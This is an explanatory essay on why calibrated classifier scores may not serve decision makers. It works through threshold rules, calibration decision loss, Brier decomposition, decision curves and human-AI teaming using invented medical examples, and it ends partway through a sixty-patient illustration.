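# Why a calibrated classifier score may not help the people who act on it

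## What does it mean for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated, and what does that promise?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or patients into ill and healthy. Most classifiers give a number between 0 and 1 rather than only naming a class, and users read that number as a probability. This reading is justified if the classifier is calibrated. The idea comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she announced a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other number she uses.

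A perfectly calibrated classifier can be of little help to the person who acts on its scores, and can even mislead them, though engineers often treat calibration as a sign that a classifier is trustworthy. The reason lies in what calibration guarantees and to whom.

Consider a doctor who must decide, patient by patient, whether to treat for some illness. A classifier reads each patient's record and shows her a *score*, the probability it states that the patient is ill. (Many papers call this the classifier's confidence.) Write y = 1 for a patient who is ill and y = 0 for one who is healthy. The classifier is *calibrated* if, for every score p that it gives out, a fraction p of the patients with that score are ill:

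P(y = 1 | score = p) = p

Calibration means only that a patient with a score of 0.6 belongs to a group in which six in ten are ill. A second calibrated classifier could give the same patient 0.3. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that the two scores don't contradict each other, because each classifier groups her with different people. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a real example. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have put her in a different category and given her a different number.

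Suppose the hospital checks its classifier against 1,000 past patients, with these invented results:

| Score | Patients | Of whom ill | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The scores are exactly right at 0.30, a little too high at the top and much too low at the bottom. The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.085.

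Real classifiers seldom give hundreds of patients exactly the same score, so analysts pool similar scores into bins, and the calibration error they measure depends on the bins they choose. Gopalan and Hu show how large this effect can be. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, one always healthy and the other always ill. A classifier that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Changing the scores to 0.499 for the healthy kind and 0.501 for the ill kind raises the expected calibration error from zero to almost one half. An analyst who uses an odd number of equal-width bins will miss this error, because both kinds fall into the middle bin. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error appears in full. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* adds that no choice of bins can both average away the noise of a finite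 sample and keep enough resolution to locate the miscalibration. A reported calibration error of 0.02 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the analyst chose the bins.

### From a score to a decision

The doctor needs more than a probability. She also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is. Let a = 1 stand for treating and a = 0 for not treating, and let the *utility* u(a, y) be a number for how good it is to take action a when the outcome is y. If the probability of illness is p, treating has an expected utility of p·u(1,1) + (1 − p)·u(1,0), and not treating has p·u(0,1) + (1 − p)·u(0,0). Treating is better when

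p·[u(1,1) − u(0,1)] > (1 − p)·[u(0,0) − u(1,0)].

The left bracket is what treatment gains for an ill patient, and the right bracket is what it costs a healthy one. As long as both are positive, solving for p gives the *action threshold*:

c = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] / [u(1,1) − u(1,0) + u(0,0) − u(0,1)]

The doctor should treat if the probability of illness is above c and not if it is below. Suppose a missed illness has utility u(0,1) = −4, a needless treatment has utility u(1,0) = −1, and the two correct decisions have utility 0. Then c = 1/(0 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 0.2, so she should treat any patient whose chance of illness exceeds one in five, even one who is probably healthy. If treatment only halves the harm of the illness, so that u(1,1) = −2, the threshold rises to 1/3.

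If correct decisions carry no loss, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error. Gopalan and Hu use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with a loss of 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for getting wet, which gives a threshold of 0.1. Höltgen uses the same example with losses of 1 and 3, which gives a threshold of 0.25. If the forecast chance of rain is 15 percent, a person with the first set of losses should carry an umbrella and a person with the second should not. A large part of the case for publishing probabilities is that both people can use the same forecast without the forecaster knowing their losses.

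### The guarantee

All of this assumed that p was the true probability. The doctor has only the score. If the score is calibrated, she can put it in the place of p and lose nothing, in the following sense: *treating when the score exceeds c does at least as well, on average, as any other rule that uses the score alone, whatever the utilities are.*

To prove this, consider a rule that uses the score alone. It has to make the same choice for all patients with the same score, since it has nothing else to tell them apart. (It could choose at random, but a mixture of two actions never has a higher average utility than the better of the two.) Because the score is calibrated, a fraction p of the patients with score p are ill. The average utility of treating this group is therefore p·u(1,1) + (1 − p)·u(1,0), and the average utility of leaving it untreated is p·u(0,1) + (1 − p)·u(0,0). The threshold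 rule picks the action with the larger average, so no other rule that uses the score alone can do better in this group. The same holds for every other score, so it holds on average over all patients.

Simeone proves the result for any number of actions and outcomes in the same way. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a score must be calibrated if taking it at face value is the best way to use it in every possible decision. Their proof needs only one decision, in which the user names a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)². A user who trusts the score names the score itself, and any gap between the score and the observed frequency reduces her average payoff by the average squared gap.

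*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) splits the guarantee into two, "no surprises" and "no regrets". The hospital's table shows the difference. The doctor with a threshold of 0.2 takes the scores at face value, so she treats everyone except the 0.10 group. She expects 40 missed illnesses, with a loss of 4 each, and 300 needless treatments, with a loss of 1 each, for a total of 460. By the same scores, she would expect a loss of 660 from treating everyone and 1,360 from treating nobody, so her choice looks better than either. If the score were calibrated, the actual losses would match these figures.

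With the actual outcomes, she misses 100 illnesses and treats 325 healthy patients, for a total loss of 725 and a surprise of 265. Her regret is smaller, at 100, but more serious, because she would have done better without the classifier. A quarter of the 0.10 group is actually ill, which is above her threshold, so she should have treated all 1,000 patients, for a loss of 625. This cannot happen if the score is calibrated and she has no other information. The threshold rule is then at least as good as any other rule based only on the score, and that includes treating everyone or treating no one, since neither requires any further information.

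The guarantee compares only rules that use the score alone. The doctor has usually met the patient, and the comparison leaves out rules that also use what she saw or heard. Even if she has only the score, acting on it is best only on average over all the cases that share that score. Simeone contrasts this with someone who knows the true probability for each observation and can choose the best action each time.

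The proof also assumed the same utilities for every patient. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in that set. He then shows that a decision maker can foresee her total utility if her predictions are calibrated on each set of cases with the same utilities. If the utilities are the same for every case, the scores need only add up correctly below a threshold and, separately, above it for her to foresee what that threshold will yield. Ordinary calibration at each score is enough to compare all thresholds.

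The stakes can differ between cases, however. Höltgen gives the example of wind, which makes an umbrella less useful. In medicine, a needless treatment harms frail patients more. If a score is calibrated only over all patients together, calculations based on it may be wrong for the frail ones. Stricter requirements on the score can't fully solve this. Höltgen notes that comparing every possible assignment of treatments to patients in this way would require perfect predictions, each 0 or 1 and each correct.

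### Measuring miscalibration by what it costs

No real classifier is perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much harm a given amount of miscalibration does. The expected calibration error is a poor guide to this. In the hospital's table, all the harm comes from the group at 0.10, because the gaps at 0.60 and 0.90 leave the stated and observed frequencies on the same side of the doctor's threshold.

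Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed measuring the harm to people who act on the score. For a given decision and its utilities, they take the best average payoff anyone could get by choosing in hindsight how to read the score, and subtract the average payoff of someone who takes it at face value. For the doctor, the difference is 725 − 625 = 100 over 1,000 patients, or 0.1 per patient. The *calibration decision loss*, which is zero only for a calibrated score, is the largest such difference over all decisions, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 so that bigger units can't inflate it. On this scale, the doctor loses 0.025 per patient. The user who loses most has a threshold just above 0.10, which means she considers a missed illness almost nine times as bad as a needless treatment. She loses about 0.067, which is the classifier's calibration decision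 loss.

The calibration decision loss is only loosely related to the expected calibration error. If the expected calibration error is E, the decision loss lies between E² and 2E, and Gopalan and Hu give examples close to both ends. Suppose a classifier gives every patient a score of 0.50 when 55 percent of them are ill. Someone who earns 1 for each correct guess, and who settles the tie at 0.50 by guessing "healthy", is right 45 percent of the time. Guessing "ill" would have made her right 55 percent of the time, so she loses 0.10. Suppose instead that the scores are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1 and each is too high by 0.05. The expected calibration error is 0.05 in both cases, so a hospital that knew only that number could not tell them apart. In the second case, though, whatever threshold a user has, only the patients in a narrow band just above it get the wrong action, and for them the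 two actions were almost equally good. The loss is at most 0.0026, almost forty times smaller than in the first case.

Hu and Wu studied sequential forecasting, where a forecaster makes a prediction each round and learns the outcome before the next. Their method keeps the calibration decision loss, summed over T rounds, to the order of √T·log T, whereas no method can keep the expected calibration error below roughly T^0.54. Protecting every user from loss is therefore easier than making every stated probability match its observed frequency.

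The calibration decision loss also has a serious defect, because nobody can estimate it from data. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain why with a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample no two patients have exactly the same score, so someone with hindsight can match each score to one patient's actual outcome. Measured on the sample, the loss from trusting the score is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is, although the true loss is zero. The measure also jumps suddenly, as the expected calibration error does. When the two kinds of patient have scores of 0.499 and 0.501 instead of 0.5, a doctor with a threshold of 0.2 still treats them all, and her patients fare the same. Her measured loss nevertheless jumps from zero to 0.5 per patient, because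 the small difference in scores now shows who is ill and she ignores it.

Two recent papers take opposite approaches to trying to fix this. Gopalan and colleagues limit how the hindsight reader may reinterpret the score. If she may use only monotone corrections, which never turn a higher score into a lower probability, a moderate sample is enough to estimate the loss. If she may instead use any smooth correction, which cannot change faster than the score does, no finite sample is enough, even to tell perfectly calibrated scores from badly miscalibrated ones. They also justify a standard repair method called pool adjacent violators, which starts from the observed frequencies and merges neighboring groups wherever a higher score has a lower frequency. Given enough data, this yields one corrected score that serves every user about as well as the best monotone correction chosen for that user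 alone, so the hospital does not need a separate repair for each doctor.

The monotone measure can miss faults that need a non-monotone correction. If patients at 0.4 are ill more often than patients at 0.5, for example, the right correction has to reverse their order. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore let the hindsight reader use any correction, but require the user to round the score to a coarse grid before acting on it. Rounding puts many patients on each grid point, so frequencies can be measured again. For a sample of T cases, the error in estimating their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, shrinks as 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/∛T for the best earlier measure with a comparable guarantee. Those logarithmic factors could cancel the advantage at the size of most hospital samples, but the new measure also had the smallest estimation variance in most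 of their experiments. In the experiments where the right correction was not monotone, it still tracked users' real losses, while a measure built for monotone corrections did not.

The resulting guarantee is loose. If the measured value is 0.05, a user who rounds as instructed loses at most 0.2, where the full range of payoffs is 1. Like every result so far, the guarantee applies only to a user who acts on the score alone.

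### How much is the guarantee worth?

In *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) argue that calibration is useful for communication, but that "beyond this property of shared interpretation, calibration doesn't mean much." When a calibrated forecaster says 70 percent, listeners know that events given that forecast have happened about 70 percent of the time.

Their reason is partly the familiar one that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If the outcomes are a random string with as many ones as zeros, always forecasting 1/2 is calibrated, and is the best constant forecast, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. The more unsettling part of their reason comes from defensive forecasting, the subject of their tutorial. This method, due to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, produces forecasts by correcting past errors, without modeling what is coming. In the simplest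 case, the forecaster repeats the last outcome, forecasting 1 if it rained yesterday and 0 if it did not. Over any stretch of days, the sum of her forecasts will be within one of the number of rainy days. More elaborate versions of this error correction, with some random rounding, achieve approximate calibration at every stated probability, even when an adversary who has seen her past forecasts picks the outcomes. A forecaster can therefore have a good calibration record without any insight into the future.

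Höltgen replies to the passage with three points. First, someone who acts on a calibrated forecast does better than someone who does the opposite of what it recommends. He admits that this is a modest benefit when the forecast is only the overall frequency, but still a benefit. Second, a calibrated predictor leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one with equal discrimination, meaning one that separates ill from healthy patients equally well. Third, calibration on the relevant sets lets people work out in advance how each policy would turn out for them, and choose accordingly.

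The second point is the strongest, and we can check it with the hospital example. If the hospital relabels the four groups with their observed frequencies, 0.10 becomes 0.25, 0.60 becomes 0.50 and 0.90 becomes 0.85. The classifier ranks patients as before and has no new information about any of them, yet the doctor's costs fall from 725 to 625. "Communication" in Perdomo and Recht's sense understates this gain. Strictly, Höltgen should say "at least as good" instead of "better", since a doctor with a threshold of 0.4 would treat the same patients before and after the relabeling. The gain also depends on the doctor having taken the old scores at face value. If she had known that 0.10 really meant 0.25, she could have made the correction herself.

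The two sides are closer than their wording suggests. Perdomo and Recht do not dispute the theorem. Their own tutorial derives forecasts that let a user do nearly as well as the best single action chosen in hindsight, though they stress that such a result is only as good as the baseline it uses. Höltgen writes that calibration should not be the only criterion of quality, because a constant forecast of the overall frequency is also calibrated. They disagree about which comparison matters. Höltgen is right that a user choosing between calibrated and miscalibrated versions of the same classifier benefits from calibration, but Perdomo and Recht are also right not to accept a calibration record as evidence that a classifier is worth consulting.

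Höltgen's third point also requires the score to stay calibrated on future patients, and he offers a bound for this. If a classifier's predictions are off by 0.2 on average over a whole population, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05. For samples of 500, that limit drops to 0.4 percent. A hospital that finds little error in a reasonably large sample is therefore unlikely to have been misled about the population it came from. The bound concerns the average error over all cases, so scores that are too high for some groups and too low for others by the same amount could go undetected. It also assumes that next year's patients will resemble the sample, and Höltgen, like Perdomo and Recht, holds that no theorem or algorithm can help with that.

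## Can a score be calibrated and still say too little to act on?

Suppose the doctor has only the score to guide her. If it is calibrated, she can do no better than to treat it as the true probability, but her decisions may still be poor.

The doctor has 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. As before, she counts a missed illness as 4 units of harm and a needless treatment as 1, so her threshold is 0.2. Score A is 0.3 for everyone. It is calibrated, and since 0.3 is above her threshold, she treats all 100 patients, including the 70 healthy ones, for a total of 70 units of harm. She would have done the same knowing only that 30% of the patients were ill.

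Score B divides the patients into two groups of 50. In the low-risk group 5 are ill, a rate of 0.1, and in the high-risk group 25 are ill, a rate of 0.5. B assigns 0.05 to the low-risk group and 0.25 to the high-risk group, half the true rate in each case. Its expected calibration error is 0.15, while A's is zero. But B's two values fall on the correct sides of the doctor's threshold, so she treats only the high-risk group. She misses 5 illnesses, for a loss of 20, and treats 25 healthy patients, for a loss of 25, which makes a total of 45. A hospital that chose between the scores by calibration error would pick A, and its loss would be 25 higher for every 100 patients.

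### Splitting the Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. For A it is (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²)/100 = 0.21. For B it is (5 × 0.95² + 45 × 0.05² + 25 × 0.75² + 25 × 0.25²)/100 = 0.2025, which is slightly better even though B is miscalibrated.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which explain this result:

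Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let w be the share of patients who receive a given score p, let r be the fraction of them who are ill, and let m be the fraction of all patients who are ill. Then:

- *Reliability* is the sum of w(p − r)² over all the scores. Despite its name it is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated score.
- *Resolution* is the sum of w(r − m)². It measures how far the groups' actual illness rates lie from the overall rate, whatever numbers the classifier attaches to the groups.
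- *Uncertainty* is m(1 − m). It depends only on the patients, and equals the Brier score of someone who states the overall rate for everyone.

The split works because the average squared error within a group is (p − r)² plus the variance of the group's outcomes, r(1 − r). The variance across all patients is m(1 − m), and sorting them into groups lowers the average variance by exactly the resolution.

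In the example, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for any score. A has no reliability penalty and no resolution. B has a penalty of 0.0325 and a resolution of 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.0075 lower than A's. If the hospital relabels B's groups with their true rates, 0.1 and 0.5, the penalty disappears and B's Brier score falls to 0.17. Relabeling can't improve A's score, because A has only one group.

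Resolution is closely related to *discrimination*, which depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A and 0.74 for B, both before and after relabeling. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues defend the AUROC as a measure of discrimination but point out that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the measure doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

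Higher resolution also doesn't guarantee that a score will help the doctor. Suppose a third classifier, C, gives ten patients a score of 1, and all ten are ill. It gives the other ninety a score of 2/9 (about 0.22), and 20 of them are ill. C is calibrated, has more resolution than B, and identifies a third of the ill patients with certainty. But it is no use to this doctor, because both scores are above 0.2 and she treats everyone, as she did with A.

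| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Cost at threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 70 |
| B | 0.0325 | 0.040 | 0.2025 | 45 |
| B, relabeled | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 45 |
| C | 0 | 0.054 | 0.156 | 70 |

C has the best Brier score of the four. The Brier score effectively averages over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and C helps only those with thresholds above 0.22. A calibrated score can change a user's decision only if some of its values are above the user's threshold and others are below it.

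### When is one score better for everyone?

A hospital or software company often has to choose a score without knowing its users' thresholds, so it would like one that is better for every user. In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) restate his result for calibrated scores.

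Suppose a user has threshold t, with losses scaled so that a needless treatment has loss t and a missed illness has loss 1 − t. For a patient whose probability of illness is p, the expected loss is t(1 − p) with treatment and (1 − t)p without it, a difference of t − p. So whenever the score p is below t, not treating reduces her expected loss by t − p. Let S(t) be the average of these reductions over all patients, counting zero for those she treats. S(t) is the score's value to her compared with treating everyone. One calibrated score is at least as good as another for every decision maker exactly when its S(t) is at least as large at every t.

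This test uses only yes-or-no decisions, but it covers decisions with any number of actions. The best expected payoff at probability p is always a convex function of p, and one can build any convex function from such threshold terms plus a straight line. The straight line adds the same amount for both scores, because every calibrated score averages to the overall rate of illness.

Relabeled B passes the test against A because anyone who has relabeled B can turn it into A by merging the two groups, and so can do whatever a user of A can do. Relabeled B and C can't be ranked, because their curves cross at t = 0.375. The doctor with a threshold of 0.2 has a total loss of 45 with relabeled B and 70 with C. A colleague with a threshold of 0.4, who assigns a loss of 3 to a missed illness and 2 to a needless treatment, has a total loss of 65 with relabeled B and 60 with C. A surgeon who would operate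 only if illness were at least 80 percent likely gets no use from relabeled B, whose highest value is 0.5, but with C she can identify ten patients who certainly need the operation. Which score is more informative depends on the user, and further work on calibration couldn't settle it because both are already perfectly calibrated.

### Comparing miscalibrated scores

Blackwell's test doesn't work for a miscalibrated score, because S(t) is then the saving a user would expect from the stated numbers rather than the saving she gets. Feng and colleagues add a correction for miscalibration that makes the curve show the actual saving, which is the average of t − y over all patients, counting zero for those whose score is above t. They define the *informativeness gap* of one score over another as the largest payoff advantage the first has over the second in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that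 each action's payoffs under the two outcomes differ by at most 1. They prove that this gap is twice the largest difference between the two corrected curves.

Each pair of scores has two gaps, one in each direction. B's gap over A is 0.15, and A's gap over B is 0.10. Both gaps occur for users with thresholds near 0.25, who consider a missed illness about three times as bad as a needless treatment. With a threshold just below 0.25, a user of B treats the high-risk group and has a loss of 40, compared with 70 for a user of A. With a threshold just above 0.25, she treats no one and has a loss of 90. B is therefore a good choice for the doctor, whose threshold is 0.2, but a bad one for a colleague whose threshold is 0.26. This difference arises because B is miscalibrated.

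A miscalibrated score can be more useful than a calibrated one without being worse for anyone. Feng and colleagues compare two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first always gives a 50 percent chance of rain. The second correctly forecasts 0 or 100 percent on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining days says 49 percent when the true rate is 51, or 51 when it is 49. No user does worse with the second forecaster than with the first. Feng and colleagues also say that a forecaster who gives 99 percent before every rainy day and 1 percent before every dry one is worse than the constant forecaster for some users, but this contradicts their own formula. Users whose threshold for acting is between 1 and 99 percent make the right choice every day, and those with a more extreme threshold always act or never act, as they would with a constant 50 percent forecast.

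The calibration decision loss is the informativeness gap between a score and its perfectly relabeled version. Nobody can estimate that gap from data, but the gap between two actual scores is easy to estimate from a sample of scores and outcomes.

Feng and colleagues tried the measure on forecasts of rain and Bitcoin prices by four language models, comparing 60 pairs across ten kinds of event. One model was rarely at least as good as the other for every user, but when they ignored advantages of up to 0.05, this held in more than 80 percent of pairs. In one rain task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the better Brier score (0.232 against 0.252) and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus the slightly better calibration error (0.358 against 0.365). Gemini's gap over Qwen was 0.215 and Qwen's over Gemini was 0.082, so they favor Gemini, which is sensible for a provider who knows nothing about the users. But the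 curves cross near 0.5, and Qwen's advantage is largest at a threshold of 0.23, so a user with a threshold like the doctor's should choose Qwen.

They also tested six standard methods of recalibration. Temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks all the scores with a single adjustable number, left some user worse off by more than 0.05 in nearly half of the cases. Histogram binning, which replaces the scores in each bin with the observed frequency, did so in roughly 30 percent. These figures are for the user who lost most, and others may have gained from the same adjustment. Even so, a hospital can't assume that lowering the calibration error will help its own doctors.

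### Net benefit

Medical researchers have had a practical tool for such comparisons since 2006. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a measure that takes account of clinical consequences but needs only the data on which researchers test the model. Their solution was to get the costs from the threshold. A doctor who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 0.2, and this implies that she counts one cancer found as worth four needless biopsies. In general, the harm of a false positive is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a true positive. The *net benefit* of a strategy for N patients is

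net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.2, the weight on false positives is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With score B, the doctor treats 25 ill and 25 healthy patients out of every 100, for a net benefit of 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Treating everyone gives 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.125, and treating no one gives zero. The maximum possible net benefit is 0.3, the share of patients who are ill. B's advantage of 0.0625 over treating everyone is equivalent to treating about six more ill patients per 100 without treating any more healthy ones.

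A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, over the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might have. Here are four points from the curves for the example:

| Strategy | t = 0.08 | t = 0.20 | t = 0.28 | t = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.239 | 0.125 | 0.028 | −0.167 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score A | 0.239 | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Score B | 0.228 | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
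| Score B, relabeled | 0.239 | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.083 |
| Score C | 0.239 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A model is worth considering at a given threshold if its net benefit there is higher than both treating everyone and treating no one. These are modest standards, since neither strategy uses any information about the individual patient.

The decision curve is closely related to the corrected curve of Feng and colleagues. At any threshold t, the difference in net benefit between two scores is the difference between their corrected curves divided by 1 − t, so both curves rank the two scores the same way there. Clinical researchers could therefore already use decision curves to compare miscalibrated scores one threshold at a time. The newer paper adds a single number for the largest advantage and a proof that these comparisons cover every kind of decision.

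### When miscalibration makes a score harmful

The table also shows why calibration matters. Relabeled B is never worse than B, and it is much better at thresholds of 0.28 and 0.40. A doctor with a threshold of 0.08 or 0.28 would do better by treating everyone than by using B.

*Calibration of Risk Prediction Models* (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015) studied how often this happens. It simulated models with weak to nearly perfect discrimination for illnesses that affect 1, 20 or 70 percent of patients, then distorted the calibrated risks in four ways without changing how they ranked patients. Miscalibration generally lowered net benefit and sometimes made a model harmful, meaning worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Models that underestimated risk could be worse than treating everyone at thresholds below the overall rate of illness, as happens with B, and models that overestimated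 risk could be worse than treating no one at thresholds above that rate. Models whose risks were too extreme could fail in both ways. Those whose risks were too close to the average lost net benefit but were never harmful. Harm was less common among models with better discrimination.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains the pattern by looking at the patients on each side of the doctor's threshold. Net benefit is negative exactly when the rate of illness among the patients she treats is below her threshold, and a model is worse than treating everyone exactly when the rate among those she leaves untreated is above the threshold. Neither can happen if the score is calibrated and she has no other information, which is why Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) could say in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* that calibration guarantees non-harmful decisions.

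The harm also occurs with real models. Van Calster and Vickers built a model on 150 Norwegian patients who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It predicts whether the remaining lymph nodes contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery has no benefit. In 315 patients from Indiana, its predicted risks were too extreme, and it was harmful at thresholds up to 0.15 and between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm, but they recalibrated and tested the model on the same Indiana patients, which makes success almost certain. They also cite a British version of the Framingham score for heart disease, which overestimated risk and was harmful at thresholds of about 20 percent and above.

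Two prostate cancer models show that discrimination and calibration can be too little for a doctor to choose between models. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.67 for the Sunnybrook model and 0.61 for its rival, PCPT, but notes that Sunnybrook was somewhat miscalibrated. In the same group of patients, 41 percent of whom had cancer, the 2015 paper found that Sunnybrook was harmful at some thresholds below that rate and PCPT at some thresholds above it. A doctor therefore has to know her own threshold before she can choose.

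A model can pass the test of harm, by beating both treating everyone and treating no one, and still lose benefit because it is miscalibrated. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point to such a model in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. Its net benefit would have been substantially higher after recalibration. They count this lost benefit as harm too, and recommend checking calibration even when a model's decision curve looks good.

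The benefit of recalibration varies widely and is sometimes close to zero. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors, its estimates were too low across almost the whole range. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.091 to 0.017, but at the commonly recommended threshold of 10 percent for more extensive surgery, net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. Based on the reported error rates, 118 more women would have had the extensive operation with the corrected scores, and 13 of them (11 percent) had cancer. That proportion is close to the threshold, so the benefits and harms of surgery almost cancelled out for these women. Classification accuracy fell from 79 to 69 percent because it gives a needless operation the same weight as a missed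 cancer.

They advise researchers to report discrimination, a calibration plot and net benefit together, and not to infer from good discrimination and calibration that a model is fit to support decisions. Researchers often don't do this, at least in cardiac surgery. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in that field, found that few studies include a decision curve, and that for most published models there is no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

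## Why can a calibrated score mislead someone who has other information?

So far the doctor has known only her patients' scores, but hospitals rarely use doctors that way. In *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) points out that if the doctor had nothing to add to the score, the hospital could automate the decision. It keeps a doctor partly because it expects her to notice things that are missing from the record, such as a patient's mood. Hullman leaves open whether that expectation is justified. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah describe how to test it by checking whether an expert can tell apart cases that the algorithm can't distinguish.

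Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 patients a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are ill. A doctor then examines all 100. Fifty look unwell to her, and 45 of those are ill. The other 50 look fine, and 25 of those are ill. The score is exactly right for the 100 patients together, but the true rate is 0.9 among those who look unwell and 0.5 among those who look fine, so the doctor, knowing which group each patient is in, should not believe 0.7 for any of them.

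Write b for the score and h for what the doctor believed before she saw it. Then

P(y = 1 | b) = Σ P(h | b) · P(y = 1 | h, b), summed over all values of h.

Calibration fixes the left side, which averages over everything the doctor might believe. She needs the separate terms P(y = 1 | h, b), which can still vary as long as their average is right. Hullman complains that people state the guarantee for calibrated scores without adding that it covers only someone who has nothing but the score. With that condition, though, the guarantee can seem to "border on tautological."

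In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that a predictor is calibrated only with respect to some way of grouping cases. Ordinary calibration groups patients by their score, but the doctor needs a number that is right for patients grouped by both their score and her own impression of them.

In the example with 100 patients, she can probably manage anyway. She starts from 0.7 and lowers it for patients who look fine. She may not know how far to lower it, since the record may already include some of what she noticed, but she knows the direction. In other cases she can get even the direction wrong.

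### Own confidence and monotone policies

The doctor's *own confidence* is her probability that the patient is ill before she sees the score. The only requirement is that patients she rates as more likely to be ill are in fact ill at least as often as those she rates lower. Her confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, and it can be as rough as "low", "middle" or "high".

A policy specifies whether she treats a patient for each combination of her own confidence and the score. It is a *monotone policy* if raising either number, or both, never makes treatment less likely. If she treats at middle confidence and a score of 0.5, she must also treat at high confidence and a score of 0.5, and at middle confidence and a score of 0.8. Monotone policies include "treat if the average of the two exceeds one half", "ignore the score", and "ignore my own impression".

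Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Theorem 3) that in some settings the score is perfectly calibrated and the decision maker's own confidence puts cases in a sensible order, yet every monotone policy has a lower expected utility than the best policy based on those two numbers. The theorem requires only that acting is better for positive cases and not acting is better for negative ones, which is the condition that gave the doctor her action threshold.

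### Sixty patients

The proof uses a small construction that is easiest to follow with sixty patients. They fall into six groups of ten, each with a different combination of the decision-maker's own confidence and the classifier's score. The other three combinations never occur.

| Own confidence | Score 0.4 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 ill | none | none | 2 of 10 (0.2) |
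| Middle | 2 of 10 ill | 8 of 10 ill | none | 10 of 20 (0.5) |
| High | 8 of 10 ill | 2 of 10 ill | 8 of 10 ill | 18 of 30 (0.6) |
| All patients | 12 of 30 (0.4) | 10 of 20 (0.5) | 8 of 10 (0.8) | 30 of 60 |

The bottom row shows that the score is exactly calibrated. The last column shows that the doctor would be too if she stated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for her three levels of confidence.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should treat a patient who is more likely than not to be ill. We can then count how many of the sixty patients get the right decision.

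*With the score alone*, she leaves the thirty patients at 0.4 untreated, which is the right decision for the 18 who are healthy. At 0.5, either choice is right for 10 of the 20 patients. She treats the patients at 0.8, which is right for 8 of them. In total, she makes the right decision for 36 patients.

*If she uses only her own confidence*, she leaves the low group untreated and gets 8 right. She gets 10 of the 20 in the middle group right whether or not she treats them. She treats all 30 in the high group and gets 18 right. The total is again 36.

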